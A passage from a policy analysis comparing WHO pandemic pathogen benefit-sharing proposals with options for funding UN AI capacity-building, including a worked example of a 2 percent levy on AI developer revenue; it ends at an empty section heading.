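No influenza pandemic has begun since 2011, so WHO has never had to collect the promised vaccine. The contracts bind manufacturers but not the governments of the countries where the factories are. If one of those governments banned exports, as India did in April 2021, a company could be unable to deliver even if it wanted to. WHO reviews each manufacturer's contract at least every four years, but it can't use those reviews to predict whether a government will block exports when its own hospitals are full.

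The framework also has a gap around gene sequence data. A company has to sign the second contract only if it receives physical virus material from the network, and one that designed a vaccine from a published sequence might never need any.

### What Article 12 promises

Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025) sets out the wider exchange. Countries are to quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential and, "on an equal footing", share in the benefits. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 percent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. WHO would distribute them according to risk and need.

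Covid gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. By early April 2021, health workers around the world had given about 700 million vaccine doses. A fifth of those doses is 140 million, almost four times the 38 million that COVAX had delivered by then.

That comparison assumes that every manufacturer took part, but the 20 percent in Article 12 applies only to "participating" manufacturers. If companies making half the world's vaccine stayed out, WHO's share of total output would fall to 10 percent. The word "targeting" also gives participants some room to deliver less than 20 percent, though they must still donate at least 10 percent.

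Article 12 guarantees less in outbreaks that fall short of a pandemic. When WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, its formal warning about a disease that threatens to cross borders, the article requires only "options" for access to vaccines and treatments, with no percentage. Ebola has caused several such emergencies but never a pandemic, so a country could supply the virus for an Ebola vaccine without WHO being guaranteed a share of the doses.

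A real-time share could also work for AI. If cloud companies had promised to give a fund 5 percent of their new computing capacity as it came online, the fund would not have to outbid richer customers during a shortage.

### Why no country can sign yet

Under the resolution adopting the pandemic agreement, countries can sign it only after the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, has adopted an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) (WHO, 2025). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this sequence uncommon in international law.

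The delay protects countries that expect to supply pathogens. The Moon Agreement took effect before states had written its sharing rules, and they never wrote them. Under the pandemic agreement, rich countries can't bring the disease surveillance duties into force and leave the vaccine terms for later. Article 12 also requires all parts of the PABS system to start operating at the same time.

But the rest of the agreement has to wait too, including a planned global supply network and a duty to try to publish the terms of vaccine purchases. For a pandemic that comes first, the resolution only urges countries to act voluntarily.

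### The federated and hybrid models

Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. Buder reports that many developing countries, working through the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, could not agree with the European Union and other industrialised countries because their positions remained too far apart. On 22 May the World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year. In July the Africa Group proposed what it calls a federated model, and the EU proposed a hybrid one.

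The table shows what each would mean for a German company that wanted to make a vaccine against a new virus from Uganda. It draws on the EU's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), and Cullinan's comparison in *Pandemic Talks* (2026).

| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the sequence data? | Uganda or a regional centre | Databases that WHO recognises, including some that require no registration |
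| What must the company do before it gets a sample? | Accept Uganda's terms and sign a contract with WHO | Sign a contract, promise to sign one, or neither, as Uganda chooses |
| What does it owe in a pandemic? | 10% of its products as a donation and 10% at cost | What its contract requires, if it takes part |
| Can Uganda share the virus outside the system? | No | Yes |

Under the federated model, the company would register once with a central catalogue, which would send its request to Uganda. The company would then analyse the data on Uganda's computers and take away only the results. The EU and others worry that this would slow research. In response, the African proposal cites a similar European system for human genomes that covers 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes.

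That comparison is more encouraging about the software than about the contracts. Half an hour is no obstacle for a company that has already signed with WHO, but one that hasn't could spend weeks negotiating. Each country or regional centre would also need reliable servers and enough staff, and it would be better to discover any shortage before an outbreak.

The EU's slides compare the supplying country's choices to a traffic light. Under green, a company gets the sample under a shipping agreement with no benefit-sharing conditions. Under orange, it must promise to sign a benefit-sharing contract, and under red, it must sign one before receiving the sample. Alexandra Finch, who works on pandemic treaties, told the campaign group Civicus that a hybrid system best reflects how scientists already share sequences, since some databases are open and others restricted. She said it would need enforceable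 duties on users and permanent identifiers to trace the data.

The green light is the hybrid model's main weakness. If Uganda chose red and a neighbour with the same virus chose green, the company could use the neighbour's sample. INBio's customers had the same advantage when they could find similar plants in Nicaragua. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, which supports developing countries in the talks, argues that a route with no benefit-sharing conditions violates Article 12.

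The EU replies that the model should be compared with today's fragmented system, because an ideal system might not attract the companies whose contracts produce the benefits. This is a reasonable concern about the federated model, since African countries can't make anyone use it. It is a weaker defence of the green light, which gives companies less reason to sign contracts.

### The dispute over binding contracts

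Both models include binding contracts, as Buder points out, but they differ on when a company should have to sign one. About 100 low- and middle-income countries want compulsory benefit-sharing in return for sharing pathogens quickly, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (2026). IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, is more worried about access, and warned in its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026) of a shift away from open sharing of pathogen data in recent outbreaks.

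In September negotiators made progress on what should happen when a country detects a dangerous pathogen. The country would assess the risk, notify WHO, share samples and sequences through designated institutions, and attach permanent identifiers to both. Negotiators didn't agree on whether any of this would be a legal duty. Some developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in remote wildlife may pose no immediate danger to people.

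Countries also disagree about sharing benefits in smaller emergencies. The EU had accepted some form of benefit-sharing in them, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. But in September some developed countries still did not want to promise vaccines or treatments in return for access to pathogens that could cause such emergencies. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that countries like theirs would accept no duty to share pathogens until this changed.

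The two-week November meeting in Geneva ended without an agreement. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March to meet the May 2027 deadline.

### Whether withholding samples gives leverage

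Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples is the best evidence that withholding them can work, since it led to the influenza framework. But Indonesia had leverage partly because H5N1 was not spreading easily between people, so foreign laboratories couldn't collect the Indonesian strain from their own patients. Companies also had a continuing interest in the flu network. Even so, Indonesia waited four years for the framework.

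Covid was very different. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days without needing a sample. The virus soon reached almost every country, so if one had refused to share samples, companies could have got them from another.

A country that carries out a threat to withhold also hurts itself. If Madagascar refuses a drug company access to a plant, it loses a possible royalty, while a country that withholds a virus during an outbreak may delay tests and vaccines for its own people.

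When the November talks opened, Pakistan argued on behalf of WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region that a sequence available "somewhere" is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan has a point about the early weeks of an outbreak, when the affected country may have the only samples. Companies may also want well-documented material to check their tests and vaccines. But the country's leverage fades as the virus spreads, so WHO would need manufacturers to sign before then.

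### Attaching the duty to sales

The campaign group KEI wants governments to use their control over markets instead. Love (2026) proposes in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a company should have to show a binding agreement with WHO before it can register or sell a pandemic product in any member country. In a pandemic emergency, the agreement would have to include the shares in Article 12. In a smaller international emergency, it would give WHO options to obtain supplies in amounts that depend on need.

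The duty would apply whether or not the company had used a sample or sequence from the PABS system. If our German company downloaded the sequence of Uganda's virus from an open database, it would still need a contract with WHO to sell its vaccine in France. WHO would not have to prove where the company got the sequence, and scientists could combine data from many countries without tracking every use.

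Love expects AI to make tracing even less practical, because nobody could show which of the millions of viral sequences used to train a model had led to a particular treatment. A duty that applies to sales avoids this problem.

Countries that want contracts tied to access are reluctant to give up control of the samples. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, rejected "a system of access by design and benefit by convenience". South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that the annex can't require countries to share pathogens while leaving users free to choose whether to join.

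KEI's proposal partly answers this, because a company couldn't legally sell a pandemic vaccine in a member country without signing. But Uganda would have to share its virus first, then depend on European regulators to enforce the rule. If access to the virus required a contract, Uganda could at least withhold the virus until the company signed.

Regulators also probably would not carry out the threat. In the worst month of a pandemic, Germany would be very unlikely to reject an effective vaccine because its maker had no contract with WHO. The proposal covers only products for the relevant disease, so Germany couldn't block the company's other drugs. Love acknowledges that governments could ignore the rule, but argues that it would provide much more leverage if enough countries applied it and donors bought only from companies that complied. The threat would be more believable if governments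 required the contracts before an emergency, because refusing a company then would not cause deaths.

The two approaches can be combined, and Love's text would let WHO keep its access contracts. Those contracts suit diseases such as Ebola, where only a few countries may have the virus and the vaccine market is small. In a pandemic, the virus is everywhere and companies want to sell in every rich country, so sales rules are a better fit. Sales rules would also apply to American companies that sell abroad, even though the United States has left WHO and the agreement will not bind it.

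Governments could more easily enforce a sales rule on AI companies than on vaccine makers, because suspending a chatbot's licence would do much less harm than refusing a vaccine in a pandemic.

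## Raising a fund for AI capacity: the UN proposals and their forerunners

The UN's proposed fund for AI would rely on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies, rather than on access contracts or sales rules. It would spend the money in countries that have almost no AI capacity. In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set a target of $3 billion. By December no donor had publicly pledged anything towards it.

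### How the proposal reached $3 billion

The idea came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres had appointed. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, proposed a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would help every country adapt AI models to its own needs and take part in international work on AI. The advisers thought no existing global fund had the size or the mandate to do this. The UN's own pooled funds had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay governments directly.

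Governments neither accepted nor rejected the fund in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month. They asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisers' recommendation into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. They limited the request to voluntary financing, which excluded a compulsory levy, before anyone had worked out how much money the fund needed.

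Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, spent over two to four years. He asked for $3 billion in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, as Patel reported in *UN chief urges $3bn AI fund, calls cost 'small price' for equity* (2026). The text of his speech, published by the United Nations, describes this as less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only for companies with revenue above $300 billion. The comparison shows that a few companies could afford the fund, but not why they should pay for it.

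### What a country would get

Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet, very few specialists and usually no national plan for AI. Those in tier 4 train their own large models. Private investors will pay for much of what tier 4 needs, and development banks can lend to the countries in the middle, but hardly anyone will invest in tier 0. The fund would therefore concentrate on tier 0 and give some help to tier 1.

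A country like Niger would get a basic package:

- a small amount of local computing power, topped up with cloud services
- datasets in local languages and on subjects such as farming and health
- existing open models that its engineers could adapt, since training new ones costs too much
- training for specialists, officials and the wider workforce
- a national AI strategy, which 84 percent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024

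The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund raised $3 billion and divided it equally among them, each would get about $33 million, less than half the estimated cost of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Over four years, that is about $8 million a year, nearly three times what Niger might receive from six seabed mines. Some of the 92 need little help, so the rest could get more. The money could pay for a national AI centre, but not for a country to catch up with the leading developers.

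### What the evidence supports buying

In November 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, published a brief on building AI capacity. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. Applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture already have documented benefits. Whether a country benefits also depends on its expertise, data and institutions, and on its ability to test the systems it uses.

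The panel found large gaps in how well AI works in many underrepresented languages. In some languages with little data, users can also bypass a model's safety protections more easily. Tests written with native speakers let a country check how well a system works in its own languages. If Niger paid twenty Hausa speakers $1,000 a month each for a year to write questions for a medical chatbot and grade its answers in Hausa, the work would cost $240,000, less than 1 percent of the country's $33 million. If the tests showed that the chatbot gave wrong doses, they would be worth more than the same money spent on chips.

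This evidence concerns how well finished tools work. It doesn't establish that giving a country a general AI centre will lead to such tools, although the fund's success would depend on that. A safer plan would start from a use that has worked elsewhere and buy the computing and training it needs. According to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, Lesotho is the first country to apply a UN method for writing national AI strategies, launched in September 2026, and has begun by asking how to get computing power with limited energy and water.

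Existing programmes mostly count what they deliver. According to BMZ Digital's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026), supporters of the Hamburg Declaration, a set of commitments on AI and development launched in 2025, reported training more than 256,000 people in AI skills and releasing open models for 61 African languages. Neither number measures whether people used the skills or the models. Guterres's report does give an outcome for a German course for officials, saying that over 87 percent of graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. But one official can't implement a national strategy alone, and several graduates from the same ministry may have counted the same strategy.

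### Where the money would come from

Guterres expects most of the money to come from governments and foundations. His main idea for companies is a voluntary contribution of 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of technology transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, participating companies would need $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower one.

The report's model for this is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Governments imposed that charge by law, which weakens the comparison. Passengers had to pay it, and rival airlines on the same route had to collect it too. A technology company that gave voluntarily might have to compete with companies that gave nothing. The Cali Fund, which also depends on voluntary payments from companies, has raised almost nothing.

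Another option is to sell bonds, as Gavi's backers did for vaccines. Bonds don't add to what donors have promised, but they let a fund spend it sooner. If ten governments each made a legally binding promise of $30 million a year for ten years, the fund could borrow against those promises at 4 percent interest and have about $2.4 billion to spend at once. Spending early suits vaccines, because a child vaccinated this year stays protected. But AI chips can be out of date within a few years, so the donors could still be paying for them after the recipients had replaced them.

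Creditors could instead cancel a country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI. This would help a government that was making its repayments, but one that had stopped paying would have to find new money for AI to get the debt cancelled.

Companies could also give computing credits, training or expert help. These gifts are useful, but their reported value would need checking, because a cloud company might list $100 million of credits at retail price when the spare capacity costs it much less.

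A steering committee that included donors, recipients and UN agencies would run the fund, and independent experts would assess the projects. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals. It could also tie payments to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That protects donors, but a country short of trained staff is more likely to miss its targets, and could lose money because of the shortage the fund is meant to fix.

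Three billion dollars is far more than the UN usually raises this way. Between 2023 and March 2026, twelve donors committed $8.6 million to its Digital Cooperation Fund, which also covers digital work other than AI, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The MPTF Office (2026), which administers the UN's pooled funds, reports that the peacebuilding fund received the most in 2025, at $143 million. An AI fund would need to raise $750 million a year, over five times as much, to reach $3 billion in four years.

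### Three earlier technology funds

Developing countries have asked for a UN technology fund before. At a conference in Vienna in 1979, they proposed one that would grow to $2 billion by 1985. Industrial countries would agree only to a voluntary interim fund for science and technology, which aimed to raise $250 million for its first two years. The $250 million target is about $1 billion in today's money, the bottom of Guterres's range.

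In 2003 Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund, which opened in Geneva in 2005. A city or ministry that joined would require its technology suppliers to give the fund 1 percent of each contract. The contribution was supposed to come out of the supplier's profit, but a supplier that expected it could add 1 percent to its bid. Joining was voluntary, and few public bodies applied the rule.

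The UN General Assembly set up the Technology Bank for the least developed countries in 2016. It helps governments assess their technological needs and get access to research. Turkey offered it a building and $2 million a year for five years.

| Fund | Target or source of income | Money raised or pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Interim fund for science and technology, 1979 | $250 million over two years | Less than $50 million |
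| Digital Solidarity Fund, 2005 | 1% of members' technology contracts | A few million euros, mostly from its founders |
| Technology Bank, 2016 | Voluntary contributions | $2 million a year from Turkey for the first five years, plus smaller gifts |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund, 2023 | Voluntary contributions | $8.6 million by March 2026 |
| Global Fund for AI, proposed 2024 | $3 billion | None publicly pledged by December 2026 |

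The 1979 fund probably fell short mainly because rich governments could already pay for science abroad through their own aid agencies, which let them choose the country and the project and take the credit. By contrast, Turkey became the host of a UN institution in return for its money. But $2 million divided among the 47 countries then classed as least developed is about $43,000 each, less than one experienced engineer costs in many countries.

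The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria also depends on voluntary contributions, yet it has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Donors could see a deadly emergency, and the fund could count the people it treated. AI capacity has no equally clear measure. A fund that promised something countable, such as tested medical tools in fifty languages, would probably find donors more easily than one that promised to move countries from tier 0 to tier 1.

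### The American position and the developing countries' demands

The United States has been hostile to UN-led work on AI. The day after Guterres asked for $3 billion, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

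These statements are about control of AI, and a fund that bought computing time for Niger would not regulate any American company. The United States could in principle pay into it without changing its position. But in New Delhi Kratsios also objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control", and he might well see both in a fund run by a committee of donors and UN agencies. American technology companies, the richest potential donors, may hesitate to give to a fund their government dislikes.

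The US administration prefers to spread American AI through exports. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, it wants other countries to adopt US technology and standards. Exports could reach paying customers faster than a UN fund would, but they offer much less to countries that can't afford the products.

In July 2026 the South Centre (2026), which represents developing countries, called for more finance for AI infrastructure, including "through the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI". It also wanted governments to treat training data as "a sovereign resource" and share in the gains from its use. The two requests would favour different countries, because payments for data would not depend on need.

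At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan backed calls to slow the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub, which would also need funding, so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

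### Rival channels

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. They plan to start with five African countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they will look for ways AI could raise productivity, and they will prepare projects and bring in investors. UNDP (2026) describes the aim as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years, which means directing money that governments, development banks and private investors already have. In October the partners were still moving from launch to delivery and reported no payments.

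They expect the money to contribute to 25 million jobs, which is $400 a job. Either most of the cost would have to come from somewhere else, or they would be claiming credit for jobs the money only slightly helped to create. Much of the finance will presumably be loans and investments, which suit a data centre with paying customers but are a poor way to fund training for regulators or the recording of a language that few companies want to serve.

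China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). Signing takes little effort, so the number of members doesn't indicate how much computing power or training the organisation will provide. China is also working through the UN. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists it among 14 countries that had named institutions for a UN-backed network on AI capacity by February. The number later passed 20, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The network can share courses and expertise without waiting for the fund, but members that need chips will still have to find someone to pay for them.

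Competition between China and the United States may bring some poor countries better offers than a UN fund would. But each power chooses its partners, and a small island with few customers and little strategic value has less to bargain with. Regional funds leave gaps too. African leaders announced a $60 billion AI fund in early 2025, but Guterres noted in his report that even if it covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing. He also warned that some recent announcements did not identify a clear source of money.

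Suppose Niger wants to give farmers advice by phone in Hausa. The AI 10 Billion Initiative could help it plan the service and find a lender, but the government would have to repay the loan, and most farmers can't afford the service. A Chinese or American company might supply the system cheaply and keep control of the model. A grant from the UN fund could pay for Hausa recordings and tests that a university in Niamey would keep, but the fund has no money.

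## A levy on AI revenue worked through with numbers

A compulsory levy could raise the $3 billion that the UN has failed to attract. If frontier AI developers paid 2 percent of their revenue, they would owe about $1.36 billion a year. Nigeria's share would be roughly $35 million, or 15 cents per person. If the American companies didn't pay, the fund would have only about $100 million to share among all countries. These figures are illustrative, and several of the inputs are assumptions.

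### Who pays, and on what

The simplest version charges companies that train frontier models on what customers pay to use them.

| Developer | Revenue, October 2025 to September 2026 | Operating result, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35.3 billion | Loss of $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI | $26.6 billion | Loss of more than $32 billion |
| Chinese developers | $5 billion (assumed) | Break even (assumed) |
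| All others | $1 billion (assumed) | Break even (assumed) |
| Total | About $68 billion | |

The Anthropic revenue comes from quarterly figures compiled by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. OpenAI's revenue is the sum of three figures. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026) gives $12.4 billion for the first half of that year. The third figure, about $4.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, is calculated from OpenAI's later growth rate. The Chinese figure is only a placeholder. Google is missing because it sells its Gemini models through its cloud and search businesses, which also sell much else, so a real levy would have to make it report Gemini revenue separately.

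Adding cloud and chip sales makes the base more than six times as large. In their latest quarters, Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, sold $107.6 billion of data centre products. With SpaceX's AI business, at $7.6 billion, the total is $173 billion.

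Much of this revenue is the same money counted more than once. SpaceX's AI revenue includes income from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). More than half of NVIDIA's data centre sales, $60.1 billion, came from the largest cloud and internet companies (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*). Suppose a customer pays a developer $100, the developer pays a cloud company $50 for computing, and the cloud company spends $30 of that on chips. A 2 percent levy on all three sales collects $3.60, or 3.6 percent of the final sale. If each company could deduct what it paid its supplier, as with value-added tax, the fund would collect $2, the same as from a levy on the final sale alone.

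The levy also has to define the final sale, because AI companies record similar sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company for $100, Anthropic can record the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of some similar sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this is why OpenAI's annualised revenue appeared as both $50 billion and $70 billion. A 2 percent levy on the $20 billion difference would come to $400 million a year. The levy should therefore apply to what the customer pays, whichever company records it.

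### How much each rate raises

| Charge | Calculation | Yearly pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of revenue, as for the Cali Fund | 0.001 × $68 billion | $68 million |
| 1% of profit, the Cali Fund's alternative | 0.01 × no profit | Nothing |
| 2% royalty | 0.02 × $68 billion | $1.36 billion |
| Windfall Clause brackets | No developer reaches the first threshold | Nothing |

Given the Cali Fund's choice between profit and revenue, every developer in the table would choose profit and pay nothing.

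The amount raised by a charge on profit also depends on how the treaty defines profit. For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, but an adjusted operating profit of about $4.1 billion, which leaves out staff share awards and some charitable donations. Its net loss was $104 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Most of that loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so a higher valuation of the company increased its reported loss. A 1% charge would raise about $41 million on the adjusted profit and nothing on the other two measures.

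Losses can postpone payment for years. Under the profit-share rule proposed for seabed miners, OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 would be carried into 2026 and increased by 10 percent, to $23 billion. OpenAI lost at least another $32 billion in nine months of 2026, so it would have to earn more than $55 billion in profit before it owed anything.

The Windfall Clause applies to a company's annual profits above 0.1 percent of world output, which is $120 billion if output is about $120 trillion. The first company to pay would be the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose net income was $125 billion in its latest two quarters alone. At the latest quarter's pace, it would earn $261 billion in a year and owe 1 percent of the $141 billion above the threshold. That is $1.4 billion, slightly more than a 2 percent royalty would raise from all the developers together. NVIDIA would owe this only if it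 had signed the clause.

### Dividing the money among countries

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) costs members about $11 million a year. Auditing AI companies would probably cost more, so this example deducts $20 million for running costs. That leaves $1.34 billion from the 2 percent royalty but only $48 million from the 0.1 percent charge, which would lose almost a third of its income.

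Average income cancels out of the geometric-mean formula proposed for seabed revenue because it is the same for every country. Each country's weight is then the square root of its population divided by its income per person. India has 1,450 million people and an income of about $2,700 each, so its weight is √(1,450 ÷ 2.7), or 23.2. The weights for about 190 countries, calculated from rounded figures, add up to roughly 440, so India's share is 23.2 ÷ 440, or 5.3 percent.

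| | India | Nigeria | Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions | 1,450 | 230 | 0.33 |
| Income per person, thousands of dollars | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| √(population ÷ income) | 23.2 | 11.6 | 0.30 |
| Share of the pool | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Yearly payment, 2% royalty | $71 million | $35 million | $910,000 |
| Per person | 5 cents | 15 cents | $2.76 |
| Yearly payment, 0.1% charge | $2.5 million | $1.3 million | $33,000 |

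Under the formula, a person in Vanuatu gets over fifty times as much as a person in India, even though the average income is higher in Vanuatu. If countries divided the money by population alone, India would receive about $240 million and Vanuatu $54,000. Nigeria would receive $38 million, hardly more than under the formula, so it has little reason to prefer one rule over the other. Excluding all rich countries from the formula would raise what each other country receives by less than a tenth, because rich countries already get very little.

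### If American or Chinese companies stay out

| Who pays the 2% royalty | Revenue charged | Left to share | Nigeria gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $68 billion | $1.34 billion | $35 million |
| Everyone except Chinese companies | $63 billion | $1.24 billion | $33 million |
| Everyone except American companies | $6 billion | $100 million | $2.6 million |
| Neither American nor Chinese companies | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

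In the last case the royalty raises $20 million, just enough to run the office. The placeholder figure for Chinese revenue matters most when the US does not take part. If Chinese developers earned $20 billion instead of $5 billion, the fund would have $400 million to share without the US, still less than a third of the full amount.

If participating countries charged American companies on local sales instead, and those sales made up 40 percent of the companies' revenue, the levy would cover $31 billion in sales and leave about $600 million to share. Nigeria would get $16 million. The 40 percent is an assumption, but charging companies where they sell would recover much of the money lost if the United States refused to take part.

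### Compared with the UN fund and free access to AI

The full 2 percent royalty would raise the UN's $3 billion target in a little over two years, while the 0.1 percent charge would take 62 years. A rate of about 1.1 percent would raise $750 million a year and reach the target in four years. However, the UN fund would concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity, while the formula would send its largest payment to India.

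Nigeria's $35 million could also buy access to models. ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan costs $8 a month, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. At that price the money would cover about 370,000 people for a year, or roughly one Nigerian in 600. At the $20 price of the most popular plan, it would cover fewer than 150,000. If we also assume that an hour on one advanced chip costs $3, Nigeria could instead keep about 1,350 chips running all year. That would be valuable to its universities, and probably a better use of the money than subscriptions for so few people.

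A fund that bought computing time one year at a time might pay a high price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. The fund could avoid this if companies paid part of the levy in computing hours, provided the treaty fixed the number of hours instead of the value companies claimed for them.

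### The choices that matter most

Some design decisions change the pool far more than others:

- If American companies don't pay, the revenue charged falls by 91 percent.
- Charging current profits instead of revenue reduces the pool to nothing.
- Moving from 0.1 to 2 percent multiplies the pool by 20.
- The choice of year changes it more than sevenfold. OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. With Anthropic's $4.6 billion, a 2 percent royalty would have raised about $350 million from the two. At their annualised rates in late 2026, about $130 billion combined, it would raise $2.6 billion.

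The last point is also a reason not to base a budget on expected growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had not risen in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections. A fund that had hired staff in Lagos based on those projections would now have to lay them off. The fund would be safer spending each year what it had collected the year before.

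The sharing formula doesn't affect the total, but it determines whether India gets $71 million or $240 million. Governments would probably argue over it at least as much as over the rate.

### How companies and governments could get round it

A developer could reduce what it owes under a profit levy by shifting profit to a supplier that charges it more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that about 81 percent of what OpenAI spent on delivering its products in 2025 went to Microsoft, as did close to half of its total costs of $34 billion. These payments are not improper, but a 10 percent increase in Microsoft's prices would have moved more than $1.5 billion of profit from OpenAI to Microsoft. An auditor of a profit levy would compare the supply contracts with what Microsoft charges unrelated customers. A revenue levy is harder to avoid this way, but a developer could still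 sell cheaply to its own subsidiary outside the treaty, which would then resell at full price, so an auditor would need to check the invoice to the final customer.

Reported losses need checking too. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion, while capefearadvisors gives a net loss of $60.4 billion. An auditor would need the signed accounts and a line-by-line reconciliation from operating loss to net loss.

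Companies could also understate their AI revenue by redefining their products. A phone company could include an AI assistant in a $50 monthly plan and claim that the assistant accounts for only $1 of it. The auditor would compare this claim with the assistant's standalone price and usage logs. Published accounts are not detailed enough for this check. SpaceX's AI segment, for example, combines leased computing with the chatbot Grok and the social network X, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) notes that the company's filing does not identify customers' industries.

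At 5 percent interest, delaying a $1.36 billion payment by a year would earn the companies $68 million, as much as the whole 0.1 percent charge would raise. Quarterly payments would be practical, since Anthropic published its results for the quarter ending 30 September on 2 November. The auditor would check the dates of bank transfers against the quarterly accounts, and the treaty should set the interest rate on late payments above the companies' borrowing costs.

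Companies could count help they already give as a contribution to the levy. OpenAI, for example, already subsidises hundreds of millions of free ChatGPT users. If a million of them were in Nigeria and the company valued their access at $8 a month, it could claim to have given the country $96 million a year, almost three times Nigeria's share of the levy, without doing anything new. To prevent this, the auditor would need usage records from before the levy began, and would count only computing credits that recipients had actually used. Governments could also cheat by cutting existing aid to Nigeria when the levy money arrived. Comparing their aid budgets with those of the previous few years would reveal this.

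### The case against the levy

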